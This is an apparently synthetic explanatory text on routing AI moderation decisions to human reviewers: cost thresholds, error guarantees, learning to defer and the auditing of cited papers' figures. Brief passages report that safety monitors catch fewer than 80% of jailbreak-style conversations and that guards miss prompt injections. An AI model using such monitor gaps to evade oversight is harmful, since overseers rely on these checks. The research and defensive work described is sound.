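A missed threat usually does more damage than a wrongly removed joke. Suppose a human review costs a platform $0.50, leaving up a harmful post costs $20, and removing a harmless one costs $2. If p is the probability that a post is harmful, the average cost is $20 × p for leaving it up and $2 × (1 − p) for removing it.

| Probability of harm | Leave up | Remove | Review | Cheapest option | Saved by review |
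|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.20 | $1.98 | $0.50 | Leave up | – |
| 2.5% | $0.50 | $1.95 | $0.50 | Leave up or review | $0 |
| 5% | $1.00 | $1.90 | $0.50 | Review | $0.50 |
| 9.1% | $1.82 | $1.82 | $0.50 | Review | $1.32 |
| 30% | $6.00 | $1.40 | $0.50 | Review | $0.90 |
| 50% | $10.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 | Review | $0.50 |
| 75% | $15.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | Remove or review | $0 |
| 90% | $18.00 | $0.20 | $0.50 | Remove | – |

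Posts with a harm probability between 2.5% and 75% should go to review. The lower threshold is C_review / C_miss, and the upper one is 1 − C_review / C_false alarm. The default action, which applies if no reviewer is available, changes from leaving up to removing at

C_false alarm / (C_miss + C_false alarm) = 2 / 22, or about 9%

A single confidence threshold can't reproduce this policy, because human reviewers check a post that is 97% likely to be harmless, while the platform automatically removes one that is 76% likely to be harmful.

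The dollar amounts are value judgments, and changing them can move the thresholds. If a miss costs $200 instead of $20, review starts at 0.25% and the default changes at about 1%, but the upper threshold stays at 75%. With a miss at $20, an automated decision costs at most $1.82 on average, so no post is worth reviewing if a review costs more than that.

Reviewer errors mainly lower the upper threshold. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of harmful posts and wrongly remove 5% of harmless ones. If p is the probability that a post is harmful, a review then costs an average of $0.50 + $2 × p + $0.10 × (1 − p), and the range of probabilities that justify review shrinks from 2.5%–75% to about 3.3%–36%. At a harm probability of 50%, removing the post costs $1.00 on average, while sending it to a reviewer costs $1.55, including the expected cost of reviewer errors.

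An operator without calibrated probabilities can choose both thresholds by testing pairs on labeled posts and keeping the pair with the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes this approach and a version that also limits the share of items escalated. Bachar and colleagues instead train a separate model to predict when the moderation model is wrong, and use its predictions to weigh the costs.

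### When the number of reviewers is fixed

If a platform's reviewers can check only 5% of posts, the platform should rank posts by how much harm a review would prevent and send reviewers the top 5%. When wrongly removing a post is as harmful as wrongly leaving one up, these are the posts the model is least certain about.

When misses and false alarms have different costs, the first posts to review are those with the highest expected cost of an automated decision. That cost is the smaller of C_miss × p and C_false alarm × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the post is harmful. In the invented example, these posts have a p of about 9%. A shortage of reviewers has the same effect as a higher price per review. At an effective price of $1.00, the range of p to review narrows to 5%–50%, and at $1.50 it narrows to 7.5%–25%.

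Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced metrics for a moderation system with limited review capacity and tested them on toxic comments. Their review efficiency is the share of reviewed items on which the model was wrong. If reviewers check a share α of all items and always decide correctly, the accuracy of the model and reviewers together is

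combined accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency

In Hu's test, Qwen2.5-32B was right on 86.4% of items overall but wrong on about 39% of the fifth it was least confident about. If reviewers corrected those errors, accuracy would rise to about 94% (0.864 + 0.2 × 0.39).

Kivlichan and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on Wikipedia discussion comments. They tested these models on other Wikipedia comments, of which about 10% were toxic, and on comments from news sites, of which about 2.5% were. Plain BERT was right on 96.3% of the news comments, but never flagging anything would have been right on about 97.5%. They therefore preferred a measure based on AUROC, the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. This measure is calculated after reviewers have corrected the items they received.

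Researchers compared five ways of estimating uncertainty, including averaging ten separately trained models. On Wikipedia comments, none of these changes to the model helped as much as changing which comments went to reviewers. Standard calibration measures were also poor predictors of how well a model worked with reviewers. On news comments, the best system combining a model with reviewers used the model with the worst Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) of those tested.

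### Least certain or most probably harmful first

Many platforms have reviewers start with the posts the model scores as most likely to be harmful. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this order with sending the least certain posts first, at review capacities from 0.1% to 20% of comments. Sending the least certain posts first gave a higher combined AUROC at every capacity on both datasets. Overall, it raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points and combined AUROC by about 0.01.

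With larger review capacities, however, sending the comments most likely to be harmful first could catch more errors. For models with standard training, this happened above a capacity of about 15% on Wikipedia and 2% on the news comments. Most of the models' errors were false alarms, and reviewers find all of these by checking every flagged comment. Where few comments are toxic, the model flags fewer, so reviewers can check them all with a smaller capacity.

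The better order also depends on what happens to posts that nobody reviews. If the platform automatically removes posts when the model is confident they are harmful, a reviewer adds little by confirming an obvious violation. But if only a person may remove a post, every unreviewed post stays up, with an expected loss of C_miss × p. The operator should then send reviewers the posts most likely to be harmful first, because leaving those up has the largest expected loss.

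Yadav also used the news-site comments to test unequal costs: 5 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. By the formulas above, comments with a harm probability between 10% and 50% are worth reviewing, and the default changes from leaving a comment up to removing it at 16.7%. Reviewing a comment at exactly 50% saves nothing, because removing it has the same expected cost.

Yadav first corrected the model's probabilities using the share of raters who called each comment toxic. The table gives the area under the cost-coverage curve for different ways of choosing which comments to escalate, where lower is better.

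| Comments escalated first | Area |
|---|---|
| Best possible order | 0.417 |
| Raw score nearest 50% | 0.504 |
| Highest expected cost, from corrected scores | 0.505 |
| Random | 0.546 |
| Corrected score nearest 50% | 0.554 |

Escalating the comments with corrected scores nearest 50% was worse than choosing at random. Escalating those with raw scores near 50% worked well, but only by coincidence, because the model was so overconfident that a raw 50% corresponded to a corrected 24%, which is close to the score at which the default changes. An operator who corrected the scores but kept escalating comments near 50% would therefore make the routing worse.

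When harmful posts are rare, the review range shifts toward posts with raw flag probabilities close to 1. Suppose 1% of posts are harmful and the operator applies the temperature and prevalence corrections from the previous section to Qwen2.5-32B. With the invented costs, review starts at a raw flag probability of about 0.996. The most valuable posts to review have raw probabilities of about 0.999999, so the operator would send the highest-probability posts first. A temperature fitted on 700 items is unreliable for probabilities this close to 1, so the operator should label extra posts in this range before relying on the exact cutoff.

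The harm from missing a violating post also depends on how many people will see it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the goal of human review as minimizing views of violating posts. A post with a 5% chance of being violating and 10,000 expected views would produce 500 violating views on average if nobody reviewed it. One with a 40% chance and 100 expected views would produce 40, so the first post should go to reviewers first.

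A review is worth less when the queue is long, because a post keeps gathering views while it waits. In *QUEST* (2021), Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues at Facebook used queueing theory and simulation to study a system with thousands of reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) adds this congestion to the standard theory of learning to defer, which assumes a fixed cost and an immediate answer from the reviewer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also lets the cost of sending an item to an expert depend on the current queue. In the invented example, an operator can require a larger expected benefit from each review as the queue grows, so that fewer posts join it.

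### Guaranteeing an error ceiling

Some operators would rather set a limit on errors than assign a number to the harm each one does. They can pick the loosest threshold that keeps errors below the limit in a labeled sample, but that threshold may produce more errors on new content than it did in the sample.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured how often this happens. They had GPT-4-turbo, since superseded, judge which of two summaries was better. Their target was for it to agree with the human majority on at least 90% of the pairs it decided. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, a threshold picked this way met the target only 47.5% of the time. Trusting every judgment with a stated confidence of at least 90% met it 42% of the time.

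Geifman and El-Yaniv guard against lucky samples with an exact binomial bound. If the model makes k errors on n labeled items above the threshold, the bound is the error rate b for which

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. If the true error rate were b, a sample with k or fewer errors would occur only with probability δ. With δ = 0.05, the operator can be 95% sure that the true rate is no higher than b. If the sample contains no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, and guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 items. With five errors in the sample, it takes about 1,050.

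The bound holds for a single threshold chosen in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv search over several thresholds, so they divide δ by the number they try. In their CIFAR-10 test, they used about 5,000 labeled images and set δ to 0.001. Loosening the limit from 1% to 5% raised coverage from 79% to 96%.

To avoid dividing δ, Jung and colleagues test thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop before the bound exceeds the limit. With 500 labeled pairs and δ set to 0.1, their system met the 90% target in 90.8% of the splits while deciding 55.7% of the pairs. It used cheaper models first and passed a pair to a stronger one only when the cheaper model had low confidence, so GPT-4-turbo made fewer than half of the judgments.

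Hu's results show how many labeled items a moderation model might need. With half the items automated, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on 4.4% of the roughly 700 it handled, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 5.9%. At the same observed error rate, it would take roughly 3,700 automated items, or about 7,500 labeled items in all, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

### Conformal risk control

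*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a weaker guarantee that needs fewer labels. The operator first chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a harmful post that the system leaves up without review and 0 for a harmful post that it catches. For each threshold λ, R̂(λ) is the average loss on n labeled items. The operator then picks the loosest threshold for which

(n × R̂(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

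where α is the limit. The added 1 treats the next item as if it were certain to be an error. With 99 labeled harmful posts and a 5% limit, the system may miss at most four of them.

This keeps the error rate below the limit on average over all the samples an operator might have drawn, but not necessarily for the sample actually drawn. In the example with 99 posts, if all the scores differ, about 44% of samples would give a threshold with a true miss rate above 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) recommends the stricter kind of guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there are enough labels.

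The table gives the smallest usable sample for each method, assuming that the model makes no errors on it.

| Limit on the error rate | Conformal risk control | Exact binomial bound, 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Standard conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The miss rate among harmful posts meets this condition if a stricter threshold only adds posts to the review queue. Selective risk, the error rate among automated decisions, does not meet it. If 100 automated decisions include two errors and a stricter threshold sends 50 of the correct ones to reviewers, the error rate rises from 2% to 4%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that can rise in this way.

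These guarantees don't require calibrated scores. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a routing score from 0.18 to 0.06. The error limit held before and after the reduction, and coverage changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Coverage depended mainly on how well the score ranked the items. A model whose scores rank its errors poorly can therefore still meet an error limit, but only by sending most items to human reviewers.

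On most platforms, violations are so rare that a program that never flags anything would meet a 1% limit on the overall error rate. The operator therefore needs separate limits for harmful posts left up and harmless posts removed. If 0.16% of posts are harmful, finding 59 harmful ones through random sampling would require labeling about 37,000 posts.

A limit on false alarms is much easier to set because it needs only harmless posts. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) demonstrates this with a 10% false-alarm limit for comments in several languages. With 999 harmless comments, the operator would use the 900th smallest toxicity score as the threshold. A new harmless comment's score would then exceed it at most 10% of the time on average.

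### Applications in 2026

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies the false-alarm method to phishing and spam emails, using 2,000 legitimate emails as the labeled sample. The system adds each new email to this sample and calculates the share of emails in it with a suspicion score at least as high as the new email's. If the share is above 10%, the system clears the email. From 10% down to 1%, the email goes to an analyst, and from 1% down to 0.5%, to a specialist. At 0.5% or below, the system blocks it. Up to 10% of legitimate emails could therefore be sent to a person or blocked. At that rate, a platform with a million harmless posts could have up to 100,000 of them reviewed or blocked.

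The guarantee substantially reduced recall for models that gave only a few distinct scores. Claude Sonnet 4 used 11. With a 1% limit on the share of legitimate emails flagged, an ordinary threshold flagged 4.0%. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o used ten scores, and its recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three randomized runs gave GPT-4o 105 distinct scores and raised its recall to 73.2%, still within the limit. Sampling may therefore be worth the extra runs when a model's written scores are too coarse to set a useful threshold.

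Schirmer and colleagues applied both kinds of guarantee to conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. Llama Guard scored the conversation's safety after each turn, and the monitor raised an alarm the first time the score fell below the threshold. False alarms stayed within the limits, but the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations at every limit tested. On another dataset, monitors using a small model trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful conversations.

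Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested language models that judge whether another model's factual answer is correct. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still unsure, it leaves the answer for a person. They used 1,000 labeled answers to choose the thresholds for treating the judge as unsure. The table shows coverage for Qwen3-14B judging Qwen3-8B's answers to two sets of questions.

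| Error limit | TriviaQA, easier | HotpotQA, harder |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |

Average error rates stayed at or below the limit in every configuration. However, the formal guarantee covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the main results use the best pair from a search over many. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this search. None of these tests used the strongest models available in December 2026, which might reach much higher coverage at the same error limits.

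### When new items differ from the labeled sample

All these guarantees depend on future items coming from the same source as the labeled ones. Bista and colleagues show that if the labeled and new legitimate items differ by ε in total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, the false-alarm limit rises from α to α + ε. For example, if a new meme replaces 2% of a platform's harmless posts, a 1% limit could become 3%.

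Thresholds may still work after a small change in the source. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later and got largely different pages, but the old thresholds still kept average error rates below the limits. But the questions and answers were the same, so this doesn't test what happens when users start posting new kinds of content.

The labeled sample can also be unrepresentative from the start. Reviewers see only the posts the system sends them, so their past decisions are weak evidence about the posts it handled automatically. An operator should label a random sample of all posts, including those the model was confident about. Bista and colleagues recommend that, after any change to the model or prompt, operators collect a fresh labeled sample, score it with the new version and reset the threshold before putting that version into use.

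## Training a separate model to decide when to escalate

A confidence threshold uses one number from the model that made the decision. An operator with several hundred or a few thousand labeled decisions can instead train a second model that uses several signals to predict which decisions are wrong. A more ambitious method, called learning to defer, also predicts whether a human reviewer would do better on the same item.

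Bachar and colleagues built a second model of this kind and tested it with nine language models. Seven of the paper's nine authors work at Zefr, a moderation company that would benefit from cheaper review.

### Two codes for inconclusive cases

Two of the moderation model's four possible answers are inconclusive. One is for cases where evidence is missing, such as a video with no transcript or with ambiguous frames. The other is for gaps in the policy, such as a rule on alcohol that doesn't mention cooking wine.

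Bachar and colleagues propose sending items coded as missing evidence to senior reviewers, and using those coded as policy gaps to update the guidelines or pick new training examples. Reviewers can't fix a gap in a rule by examining one post more closely, and unless someone rewrites the rule, the next reviewer may decide the same case differently.

These answers made up less than 5% of the video data. Each item still needs a decision that can be right or wrong, so the program asks the question again and allows only yes or no. It keeps the original code as a signal for the second model.

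The experiments test whether the codes help predict errors, but not whether the model picked the right reason, which matters if one of the codes triggers a policy change. An operator could check the model's reasons by having reviewers record whether the problem with each inconclusive item was missing context or an unclear rule.

### Predicting errors from several signals

The second model receives three groups of signals about each decision:

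- token probabilities, including the largest probability, the entropy and the gap between the two most probable answers
- verbalized confidence, both the percentage and the band
- the two inconclusive codes.

Bachar and colleagues computed most of the probability signals twice, once over the five most probable tokens and once over only the four valid answers. They left out signals from written reasoning, which had inflated confidence.

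The second model is a ridge regression, which adds up the signals with a weight for each. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − (w · f(xᵢ) + b))² + λ‖w‖²

where zᵢ is 1 if decision i was right and 0 if it was wrong, and f(xᵢ) is the list of signals for that decision. The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, the regression could give a huge positive weight to one signal and a huge negative weight to another that carries nearly the same information, and such weights work badly on new items. A further step turns the output into a probability that the decision is right. The program escalates every decision below a threshold, which it picks using part of the training data.

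Bachar and colleagues used two datasets. OpenAI's moderation set has 1,680 English texts with labels for several categories, and each pair of a text and a category counted as one decision. The other set has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content. They used about 3,500 text decisions for training and 900 for testing, and about 800 video decisions for training and 300 for testing. To get enough errors to learn from, they discarded many of the correct decisions.

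The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a correct decision gets a higher score than a wrong one (50% is no better than guessing). The single signals are the largest probability, the gap between the top two answers, and entropy.

| Model | Text: best single signal | Text: second model | Video: best single signal | Video: second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 83.6% | 93.5% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
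| gpt-4o | 90.5% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 91.1% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 82.2% | 87.6% | 75.2% | 68.3% |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 85.7% | 89.8% | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | 82.8% | 86.3% | 62.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 92.1% | 74.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 70.8% | 70.7% |

On text, the second model ranked errors better than token probability did for all seven models tested, but the gain was large only where token probability had been a weak signal, and it was almost zero for gpt-4o. The text results may be somewhat inflated, because each text produces several decisions and the paper doesn't mention keeping them all in either the training data or the test data.

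On video, the second model clearly helped three of the nine models, made little difference to five, and made the ranking for gemini-2.5-flash-lite seven points worse. With only 45 errors per model in the video test, an AUC near 75% has a standard error of three or four points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The second model also had less than a quarter as many video decisions as text decisions to learn from.

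Bachar and colleagues also retrained the second model without each group of signals in turn. On text, removing the token probabilities caused the largest increase in costs for most models. Removing verbalized confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. The inconclusive codes mattered most for the two flash-lite models. With GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3, an operator would have only verbalized confidence and the inconclusive codes, and Bachar and colleagues didn't test how well those work without token probabilities.

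### Recalculating the savings

Most of the saving reported in the paper comes from an error in the cost formula. On the text set, the reported cost was $127 for always trusting gpt-4o-mini and $38 for escalating with the second model.

The published F1 scores and numbers of reviews make it possible to work out how many errors reviewers received. For gpt-4o-mini they fit a test set of 900 decisions with 150 errors. The second model escalated 148 decisions, of which 105 were errors and 43 were correct, and it let 45 errors through. (The extended version of the paper by Bachar and colleagues gives 150 errors. The conference version gives 135, which doesn't fit the scores.)

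The best single-signal rule for gpt-4o-mini, which used the gap between the top two answers, escalated 331 decisions and caught 117 errors. The second model caught almost as many errors with fewer than half the reviews.

The paper calculates cost as

C_error × missed errors + (C_review − C_error) × caught errors + C_review × correct decisions escalated

A caught error already lowers the total by not appearing among the missed errors. The middle term then subtracts C_error for it again, so each caught error earns its saving twice. Subtracting it would make sense if the formula measured the change from always trusting the model, but then it shouldn't also charge for missed errors. The total cost should be

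C_error × missed errors + C_review × all reviews

Bachar and colleagues assume that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. If 150 errors cost $127, one error costs about $0.85 and one review about $0.54. The 45 missed errors then cost $38 and the 148 reviews cost $80. The total is $118, which is 7% less than the cost of always trusting the model. The reduction would be 70% if only the missed errors were counted.

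The same calculation works for five of the seven models, but the figures published for gpt-4o and Qwen3-14B don't fit a test set of this size.

| Model | Errors caught, of 150 | Reviews | Reviews that found an error | Published cost | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 105 | 148 | 71% | $38 | $118 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 108 | 162 | 67% | $41 | $123 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 123 | 212 | 58% | $45 | $138 |
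| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | 119 | 238 | 50% | $69 | $155 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 111 | 227 | 49% | $77 | $156 |

For three of the five models, escalation costs more than the $127 for always trusting the model.

The published totals fit slightly different prices, about $0.94 per error and $0.64 per review. At these prices, the paper's formula reproduces all five published costs to within a dollar, which is good evidence that the double credit produced them. Without the double credit, gpt-4o-mini's total is $137, compared with $141 for always trusting the model, so the saving is even smaller.

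So little remains because the ratio is 0.64. Under the cost rule in the previous section, a review then pays for itself only if the decision has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Few escalation systems can find a group of decisions with an error rate that high. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a review on reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error on the customers a business would lose because of it. That is a reasonable way for a company to price its service, but it doesn't measure the harm to a person who receives a threat.

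If a review cost only a tenth as much as an error, the second model would cut gpt-4o-mini's cost from $127 to about $51. The gap rule would cut it to about $56, but would need more than twice as many reviews. Cheap reviews therefore make escalation worthwhile but leave less reason to train a second model, unless reviewers are in short supply.

The extended version tests other ratios, but its figures can't be right. Under the paper's formula, the cost of a fixed set of decisions rises steadily as reviews get more expensive. However, the reported cost for gpt-4o-mini, measured in units of one error, falls from 78 to 38 as the ratio goes from 0.4 to 0.64, then rises to 178 at 0.9.

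Reviewers would also find errors in a smaller share of escalated decisions in live use, because errors would be rarer than in the test, where one in six decisions was wrong. Suppose gpt-4o-mini were wrong on 5% of live decisions, and the second model still escalated 70% of the errors and about 6% of the correct decisions. Reviewers would then find an error in 39% of the decisions they reviewed, compared with 71% in the test.

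The double credit also hides the second model's failure on video. Bachar and colleagues report that it cut gemini-2.5-flash-lite's cost from $51 to $40 and reduced escalations from 90 to 20. The scores imply that those 20 reviews caught 8 of the 45 errors. Without the double credit, the cost is about $47, which is more than the $42 it would have cost to always trust the model.

### Learning to defer

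Reviewers may be excellent at recognizing threats but poor at judging slang they don't use. A model that predicts only the language model's errors can't account for this difference. Learning to defer does so by training on both the language model's errors and the reviewers' errors.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the objective for a classifier h and a deferral rule r, where r(x) = 1 means that a person decides item x. If y is the reference label and m is the person's decision, training should minimize the average of

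1[h(x) ≠ y] × 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] × 1[r(x) = 1]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. An item therefore counts as an error if the classifier keeps it and gets it wrong, or if the person receives it and gets it wrong. The best possible rule is to defer whenever

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(classifier is right | x)

Two invented comments show how a separate escalation model differs from a confidence threshold of 80%. Comment A is in a dialect that most of the reviewers don't speak. Comment B is a veiled threat that refers to an earlier argument, which reviewers can look up but the model cannot.

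| Comment | Model is right | Reviewer is right | Threshold of 80% | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 55% | Reviewer decides | Model decides |
| B | 82% | 97% | Model decides | Reviewer decides |

The threshold sends comment A to a reviewer because the model is unsure, but the reviewer is more likely than the model to get it wrong. Over 100 comments like A and 100 like B, the threshold produces about 63 errors (45 by reviewers on the A comments and 18 by the model on the B comments). Learning to defer sends the B comments to reviewers instead and produces about 41 errors (38 by the model and 3 by reviewers). Both methods use 100 reviews.

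This method accounts for the price of a review in the same way as the cost rule. If a review costs $0.50 and an error costs $5, as in the earlier example, escalating a comment is worthwhile only when the reviewer is more than 10 percentage points more likely than the model to be correct. Comment B meets this condition.

The model would still be wrong on 38% of comments like A. Learning to defer only picks the better of the two available options, so an operator who sees many such comments should probably hire reviewers who know the dialect.

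### How the training works

The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) distinguishes two ways to train such a system. Staged learning trains the classifier first and then the deferral rule. Joint learning trains them together, so the classifier can concentrate on items that people get wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag's method is joint. They give a neural network one output for each label and one more for "defer". If q stands for the probabilities the network gives these outputs, the penalty on each training item is

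−log q(y) − 1[m = y] × log q(defer)

If the person got the item wrong, the second term disappears and the network learns only the correct label. If the person got it right, the network also learns to raise the probability of "defer". Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs settle at

q(label) = P(label | x) / (1 + P(person is right | x))

q(defer) = P(person is right | x) / (1 + P(person is right | x))

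The denominators are the same, so deferring whenever "defer" has the highest output is exactly the best rule given above.

Joint training helps most when the classifier is small or has little training data. In one image classification test, a simulated expert always labeled five of the ten classes correctly. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a system that used separate models of the classifier's and the expert's reliability.

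An operator who uses a commercial language model can't change its weights, so only staged learning is possible. The operator would train one model to predict the language model's errors and another to predict the reviewers' errors, then compare the two predictions for each post.

Both approaches need reviewers' decisions on items whose reference labels come from someone else. This is a serious obstacle because many platforms treat the reviewer's decision as the reference label. Reviewers then appear to be always right, and the rule sends everything to them unless it includes a penalty for each review. An operator can avoid this by having several reviewers judge a sample of posts independently and comparing each reviewer's decisions with the majority decisions of the others.

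*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models how the choice of posts to review affects what a content moderation AI can learn, since reviewers' labels become its training data. If the AI is confidently wrong about some kind of post, reviewers never see those posts and so never provide the labels that would correct the mistake.

### Tests on offensive tweets

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on 24,783 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The classifier, a small neural network, was right on 89.5% of tweets by itself. A program simulated the expert by giving the correct label with a set probability, which depended on whether another model had identified the tweet as African-American English. The rest of the time, the program usually picked a label at random.

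In one version, the expert's probability of being right was set at 75% for tweets in African-American English and 90% for the rest. The jointly trained system was right 92.9% of the time. A staged system, which compared the classifier's confidence with a separate prediction of the expert's reliability, was right 92.4% of the time. The results varied by 0.2 and 0.4 points between data splits, so the half-point difference is small. An ideal rule that used the expert's exact error rates reached 93.2%, so neither system had much room to improve.

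The systems differed more in how they treated tweets in African-American English compared with other tweets. Mozannar and Sontag measured the gap between the false-alarm rates for the two groups. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups, but it grew to 45 points when the staged system combined the two. Adding an even-handed expert can therefore make a system less fair, depending on which tweets the expert receives. For instance, if the classifier is unsure mainly about harmless tweets in standard English, the expert corrects false alarms on those tweets, while the classifier's confident false alarms on African-American English remain. Joint training didn't reduce the gap significantly.

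Real platforms have many reviewers with different strengths. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) trained a classifier together with a system that gives each reviewer a weight for each post. They started with about 25,000 tweets from the same collection and 20 simulated reviewers, 15 of whom were less accurate on African-American English and five less accurate on other tweets. The classifier alone was right on 89% of tweets, and the combined system on 92%. A version that minimized the error rate of the worse-off group reached 98%, so fairness and accuracy improved together in this simulation.

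They then replaced the simulated reviewers with 170 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. About ten of them labeled each of 1,471 tweets. The workers' accuracy against the reference labels ranged from 38% to 98% and averaged 77%. Of the workers, 92 were more accurate on tweets that weren't in African-American English, by 8.5 points on average, and 75 were more accurate on those that were, by 7.1 points.

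| System | All tweets | African-American English | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 78% | 80% | 76% |
| Classifier and reviewers | 85% | 83% | 87% |

Most of the improvement was on tweets outside African-American English, and the gap between the groups didn't shrink. A majority vote of the workers was right on about 87% of tweets, so the trained system did no better than asking everyone. It didn't save much labor either. When Keswani and colleagues limited how many workers the system could consult, it matched or beat the classifier alone only if it could pick about 60 of the 170. Each worker had labeled fewer than 100 tweets, which was apparently too few for the system to learn each worker's strengths.

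Neither study used a language model to make the decisions, and a stronger classifier would change which items people handle better than the classifier does. The results with real workers suggest that getting enough labelled data could be difficult. A platform's reviewers handle far more posts than these workers did, but the platform would need reference labels from other people for many of those posts.

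### Routing with language models

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) applied both ideas to language models, using discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A language model first labeled each discussion as toxic or not and scored it on several categories that describe its tone and how it develops. A separate model used those scores to predict whether the label was wrong, and people made the final decision on every label it marked as doubtful. The researchers trained and tested this second model on older discussions that people had labeled, then applied it to a new collection from 2024.

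A separate escalation model doesn't need token probabilities. The category scores may help because they describe the content. For instance, the escalation model could learn that the language model often mislabels blunt technical criticism as toxic, even when it is fully confident.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses a prompted language model as the router. It reads each question before anyone answers it and assigns it to an AI assistant or to a human rater who has internet access but no special expertise. The AI assistant is the default because it does better on most questions. The prompt lists patterns in a small set of questions on which people clearly do better, and the router may choose a person only if a question matches one of these patterns.

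A prompted router needs far less training data than learning to defer, and people can read and change its rules. But it routes each case before the AI assistant answers, so it can't use the assistant's confidence. It can also recognize only weaknesses that somebody has already found and described.

### Estimating whether a closed guard is right

Some operators can't train on their own data. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, Microsoft, 2026) considers AI services whose privacy rules forbid staff to read what users write. These services may also use a commercial guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", without a confidence score. CorrectGuard trains a separate evaluator on public labeled data. The evaluator takes an input and the guard's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is right.

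Faulkner and colleagues used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, other attacks on AI systems, and harmless prompts. They trained each evaluator on 12 of the datasets and tested it on the other, repeating this until every dataset had been the test set. This test is harder than the one Bachar and colleagues used, which trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, and closer to what happens when users send something new.

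Three open-weight guards served as substitutes for closed ones. The table shows the guards' accuracy and how often two evaluators correctly predicted whether a verdict was right. One evaluator was GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten examples, and its figures are for the best of three versions. The other was Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Faulkner and colleagues fine-tuned for the task.

| Guard | Guard's verdicts that were right | GPT-5.4's predictions that were right | Phi-4's predictions that were right |
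|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 76% |

Both evaluators added information, because always predicting that the guard is right would only match the guard's own score. The gain was largest for the weakest guard and varied between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the three GPT-5.4 versions improved on the guard in only six to eight of the 13 datasets.

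With only two possible verdicts, predicting that "safe" is wrong is the same as answering "unsafe". A service that reversed every verdict GPT-5.4 judged wrong would therefore be right on 84% of inputs with Granite Guardian. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at classifying these inputs than a guard with 2 billion parameters. Faulkner and colleagues didn't report how well GPT-5.4 classifies the inputs directly, so it is unclear how much the guard's verdict contributes.

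All three guards missed about half of the harmful inputs (46% to 59%) but raised few false alarms (6% to 10%). Several datasets contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or web page that an AI system reads. A guard built to catch harmful content may miss nearly all of these, and errors with such a clear pattern are easier to predict than scattered ones.

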